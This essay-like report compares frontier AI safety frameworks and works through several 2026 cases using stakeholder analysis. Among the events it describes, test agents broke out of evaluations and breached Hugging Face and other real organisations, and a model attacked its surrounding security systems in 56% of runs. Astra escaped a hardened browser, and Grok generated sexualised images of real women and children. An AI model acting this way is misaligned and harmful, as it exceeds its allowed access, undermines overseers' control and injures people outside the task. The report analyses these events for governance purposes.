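The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July 2026 has four thresholds, none of them for cyberattacks. Two cover models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new ones. The other two cover systems with enough access and independence to sabotage the organisations that rely on them, and systems that could automate or dramatically speed up research.

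OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets capability thresholds for cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows the same pattern with its Critical Capability Levels, and in April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas.

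These policies apply only to very large harms. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger must also be plausible, measurable, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. The hoax calls in the voice-copying example, with about twenty deaths a year, would fall far short of the definition of severe harm, as would most fraud and any single faked image. Developers handle these harms through other rules, such as usage policies, which don't necessarily delay a release.

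The companies also disagree about which dangers their frameworks should cover. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it did not fit the criteria. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing. A few months later, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation", the misuse of a model to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that the company tests for this partly through studies with human participants. A persuasive model from either company could mislead the same people, but the risk to them can hold up a release only at Google DeepMind.

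Anthropic made an even larger change, though the people affected stayed the same. Its earlier policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other companies did. Since February 2026, it has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations by itself. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. That may be true, but Anthropic's duty to a bystander now depends on what its competitors are doing, even if the risk she faces from its models is the same as before.

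Even the measurements depend on judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective assessment than the company would like (Anthropic, 2026).

### Where affected people enter the policies

Under its policy, Anthropic considers affected people in a single step, the "risk-benefit determination". Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report, in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models to the world justify the remaining risks. This determination resembles the synthesis that Goodpaster found missing from stakeholder analysis, but the policy contains no rule for making it. Anthropic doesn't have to list the people who benefit and the people at risk separately, so a report could justify a danger to one group by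 a benefit to another.

Anthropic's experts draft the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models being just as dangerous. At least 200 employees see the full report. The Trust can request an outside review, but the reviewers must be experts in testing AI and have no financial interest in the company. The process doesn't require Anthropic to consult people who would be harmed if its judgement were wrong.

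Google DeepMind makes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the framework's latest version, welcomes the new capability levels but criticises the company for still relying on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

OpenAI has gone further in naming outside groups, though mostly groups with expertise or power. Coulton's *OpenAI* (2025) reported that the company planned a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that when OpenAI concluded in August 2026 that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyber abilities, it told the US administration that it would delay the release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) also named safety institutes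 and civil society among those the company would work with. Charities and campaign groups might speak for people who would lose money or medical care in a cyberattack, but OpenAI gave them no part in the decision.

The law also requires developers to disclose some information. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI still bases its decisions about the most serious risks on its Preparedness Framework.

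### Duties by type of model and release

The Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, campaign groups and academics, published *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. The guidance gives a developer a list of practices based on the type of model and the type of release. The developer picks specialised, advanced or frontier for the model, then open weights, hosted access, closed development or a research release. A significant update to the model is a reason to go through the guidance again.

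The Partnership puts a model that can impersonate voices in the advanced category even if it does nothing else, because people find it hard to tell synthetic speech from real speech. This improves on a threshold that requires evidence that a model could kill thousands of people, because the developer of the hypothetical voice-copying model would have duties from the start.

The guidance also distinguishes "baseline" practices, the suggested minimum, from "recommended" ones, which go beyond it. For a specialised model with open weights, the baseline includes channels for feedback from application developers, consumers and other direct users. Seeking out indirect stakeholders' views and using affected people's views in development and policy decisions are only recommended. A developer could therefore meet the minimum without hearing from anyone who doesn't use its product.

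People who label data are better protected, since the baseline for the same kind of model includes paying them more than the local living wage and letting them opt out of tasks. They are easier to protect because they have a contract with the developer or a firm it hires. The people who are hardest to reach get the weaker form of protection, even when the developer publishes weights it cannot recall.

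### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and chose its first users largely by how many people depended on them. The model was better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). It had found thousands of serious flaws that nobody knew about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting.

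Security specialists could use these findings to repair software, and criminals could use them to break into it. Anthropic explained in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, that it decided against general release because of the large increase in capabilities. A comment on *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, quotes the card as saying that the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy. This is consistent with the policy, which has no cyber threshold. The best-known restriction of 2026 was therefore a separate judgement by the company, and its written rules would have allowed it to decide otherwise.

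Anthropic gave partners access to the model through Project Glasswing. The eleven launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

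The partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by early June, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications, as well as companies and non-profits whose code other organisations rely on. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining.

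### Choosing partners by the people behind them

The selection protects people without consulting or identifying them. If engineers repair the software that runs a country's hospitals, patients benefit even if they have never heard of Anthropic. Each partner roughly represents its customers and has good reason to do the job well, since a breach would hurt the partner too. For large populations that nobody can consult, this is a sensible way to use a stakeholder map to decide who gets access.

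It is less clear how much the number of people at risk influenced the choice, because several launch partners also have power over Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services, and Amazon and Google are investors in the company. A developer that ranked organisations by their power over it would have chosen many of the same ones. The June expansion is better evidence that the number of people at risk mattered, because a water company or a non-profit that maintains shared code has much less to offer Anthropic commercially.

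The figure of 100 million also cannot measure how much good each new partner does. If only 100 of the roughly 200 partners each had that reach, the total would be 10 billion, more than the world's population, so the same people must depend on many partners. Such a total counts someone who uses an iPhone, banks with JPMorganChase and uses Google's browser at least three times. It may leave out someone whose clinic runs on software that a local firm wrote fifteen years ago.

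The main objection is that smaller organisations and poorer countries remained exposed. A large software company usually has a security team already, so access to Mythos Preview may reduce its risk only slightly. Suppose access cuts the yearly chance of a serious attack on a vendor with 100 million users from 2% to 1%. That spares an average of one million people a year. A water company with one million customers and no security staff might cut its chance from 30% to 5%, which spares an average of 250,000. Giving access to five such water companies would therefore spare more people than giving it to the vendor, although each company serves far fewer people.

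Those left out may also become worse off. When a vendor publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw and then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Large companies usually update quickly, but a small hospital with old computers and one technician may take months.

This objection has good replies, though they don't remove it. Small organisations that use Linux, a widely used operating system, receive repairs to its kernel, or core, for free, which is a strong reason to begin with shared software. The water company in the example would also need people to act on what the model found. Anthropic reported that the slowest part of the work was now checking, disclosing and repairing flaws, so a list of 500 flaws would be little use to an organisation that could fix ten. Every additional user also makes it more likely that someone will misuse the model or let an outsider use it.

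Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers, not only its partners, would need the most advanced tools. It gave two main reasons for not opening access immediately. First, as far as it knew, nobody had yet built safeguards strong and precise enough to stop misuse without blocking defenders. Second, it thought other companies would probably have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so the most critical software had to come first. Meanwhile, it released a security product based on its public models and promised to extend the programme to more countries.

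These reasons justify a temporary order of priority better than a permanent one. In October 2026, Anthropic replaced the fixed group of partners with an expanded Cyber Verification Program, in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access. Smaller organisations can now seek access themselves, but only if they know about the programme and have someone qualified to apply.

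### The US directive

In June 2026, the US government overrode Anthropic's decisions about who could use its new model. The company had just released the model in two forms, which its system card describes. Fable 5, for general use, had extra safeguards that blocked tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 was the same model without the relevant safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, beginning with those in Project Glasswing. The government then issued an export control directive to suspend all access to both, according to Anthropic's announcement.

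Export controls are laws that limit which goods and technologies may reach other countries or their citizens. The directive applied to both the version Anthropic considered safe for the public and the one it had reserved for partners, regardless of how many people a partner protected. In Mitchell and colleagues' terms, the government was a definitive stakeholder, and its demand was met immediately.

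By October, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1, a successor to one of the suspended models, at all three levels of its Cyber Verification Program, and access again depended on the company's own vetting.

The episode complicates the case for hosted access, because a government with authority over the developer can also withdraw a model. A hospital abroad that relied on Mythos 5 for its defence would have lost access through no fault of its own. A stakeholder map for a hosted model should record who would be left unprotected if access ended suddenly, and which governments could end it.

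### Tiered access to Astra

OpenAI faced a similar problem three months later and released its model much more widely. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. In tests, Astra broke out of a hardened web browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI had delayed parts of its development and release for several weeks, as its framework required, while it strengthened the safeguards.

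Two days later it released the model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls its most capable broadly deployed model. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for the most advanced security work. According to Fortune (2026), these included defenders of critical infrastructure and the US government, but OpenAI declined to name them. Outsiders therefore could not ask who was missing from the group, as they could with Anthropic's named launch partners.

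OpenAI has since controlled this access through a programme called Daybreak. It had announced two levels, Blue and Red, in August, arguing in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that trusted defenders everywhere needed strong tools before attackers could use AI at scale. The table shows the rules for GPT-6 Astra at the end of November, as listed on OpenAI's help page.

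| Level | Who can have it | How Astra treats security requests |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary users | Standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals aged 18 or over, companies and governments, after approval | Standard safeguards, unless the user belongs to an organisation approved for Red |
| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses and enterprises | Fewer refusals |

When OpenAI reviews an application, it considers the applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the risk, the intended use, and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Paying more does not guarantee approval. The cybersecurity criterion resembles Anthropic's interest in partners that protect many people, but OpenAI sets no figure for it.

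An independent researcher who looks for flaws in software used by small charities can apply for Blue and get fewer refusals from OpenAI's less capable models. She normally cannot get fewer refusals from Astra, because individuals cannot apply for Red. OpenAI requires Red approval from everyone who wants fewer refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version. As the models improve, people who work outside large organisations fall further behind. It helps somewhat that an approved firm may test a charity's systems with the charity's authorisation, but the firm may not share its access.

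Anthropic and OpenAI had much the same groups to consider: defenders, attackers and everyone who depends on vulnerable software. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April, while OpenAI released a restricted version of Astra to the public in September. The most likely explanation is confidence in safeguards. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get round the rules, against 59% for its previous model, and it added other filters to catch what the model let through. Anthropic also moved towards public release with Fable 5 in June, once it had stronger safeguards. A stakeholder map shows who would suffer if safeguards failed, but not how likely that failure is.

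### People in altered images

In the first weeks of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real women and children to show them undressed or in revealing clothes. Many of the women had never used Grok, and some found the altered images in public replies to their own posts.

This group was foreseeable. People had been making fake sexual images with AI since 2017, and Stanford HAI's researchers had warned in 2024 that image models added considerably to the risk. A developer that worked back from past incidents, as *Not My Voice!* does for speech, would have put the people in the photographs near the top of its map. X also made the risk greater than a separate image program would, because it supplied the photographs, the tool and the audience in one place.

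The company first responded by limiting image generation on X to paying subscribers. This may have made abusers easier to trace, but it did not protect the people in the photographs from anyone willing to pay. Indonesia and Malaysia then temporarily blocked Grok, and Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation. By mid-January, X had announced that it would stop Grok on its platform from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes, even for paying users.

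The sequence closely matches Mitchell and colleagues' account. The women had legitimate and urgent claims from the first day, but the stricter rule came after governments had taken up their case. Capability thresholds would not have helped them sooner. xAI is one of the twelve developers in METR's comparison, so it had a safety policy. But thresholds for severe risks are a poor fit for a harm that affects one person at a time and needs no unusual capability, whereas a rule about consent would have covered it.

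### Users attached to GPT-4o

OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o hurt existing users. On 7 August 2025, the company introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some described GPT-4o as a friend or companion. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days, and its chief executive promised plenty of notice if the company ever withdrew the model again.

OpenAI had seen signs of such attachment before it released the model. Its 2024 system card for GPT-4o discussed emotional reliance and reported that some early testers had spoken to the model as if they had formed a bond with it. According to OpenAI's account in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages, had access to GPT-4o for several months to find problems before launch. OpenAI could not have interviewed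 people then about a dependence that would only develop over the following year, but it could have looked at emotional reliance again before it switched the model off.

OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. It explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Since ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, that was probably hundreds of thousands of people. The percentage also doesn't measure how much the model mattered to them.

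The case for withdrawing GPT-4o was serious. Several families had sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with the model had contributed to suicides. If the allegations were true, a severity ranking would put the danger to vulnerable users well above the distress of losing a familiar chatbot, and some of the people most attached to the model may have been among those at greatest risk. But that danger would not have justified removing the model overnight in 2025. Notice, help with the change and a way to keep old conversations would have reduced the distress without keeping the model available indefinitely.

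OpenAI did change two practices. It gave two weeks' notice the second time, though that is arguably not "plenty". In October 2025, it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Those tests may prevent some attachments from forming, but they don't determine what the company owes to people who are already attached.

### Organisations breached during tests

In 2026, developers' own tests harmed organisations that had no part in them. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed cases in which models reached real organisations during evaluations.

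A stakeholder map that starts at release leaves these organisations out, because the harm happened before anyone outside could use the model. Nobody could have predicted which organisation an agent would reach, but the risk to outside organisations in general was foreseeable, since a developer that asks a model to attack computers has to consider what happens if the model gets outside the test environment. Human security testers deal with the same danger by agreeing in advance which systems they may touch.

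OpenAI's framework left a gap by requiring safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level. Astra was the first model at that level and was not involved in the breach, so the models responsible were below Critical. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards it already used for customers, which were stricter than those in its tests, would have prevented the incident.

In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, is one of the company's main training methods. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company used the time to harden its research systems and extend its monitoring. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting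 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed and that OpenAI decided to rewrite the Preparedness Framework. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards that begin during research and included a section on disclosing incidents.

OpenAI also built a new test that gives a model a very hard task and the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. Its previous model, tested without the safeguards used for customers, tried to attack them in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around an incident it already understood, and a simulation cannot show how a model would behave in situations nobody has thought to test. Network controls that hold even when a model misbehaves protect outside organisations better, as does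 a duty to tell them quickly when those controls fail.
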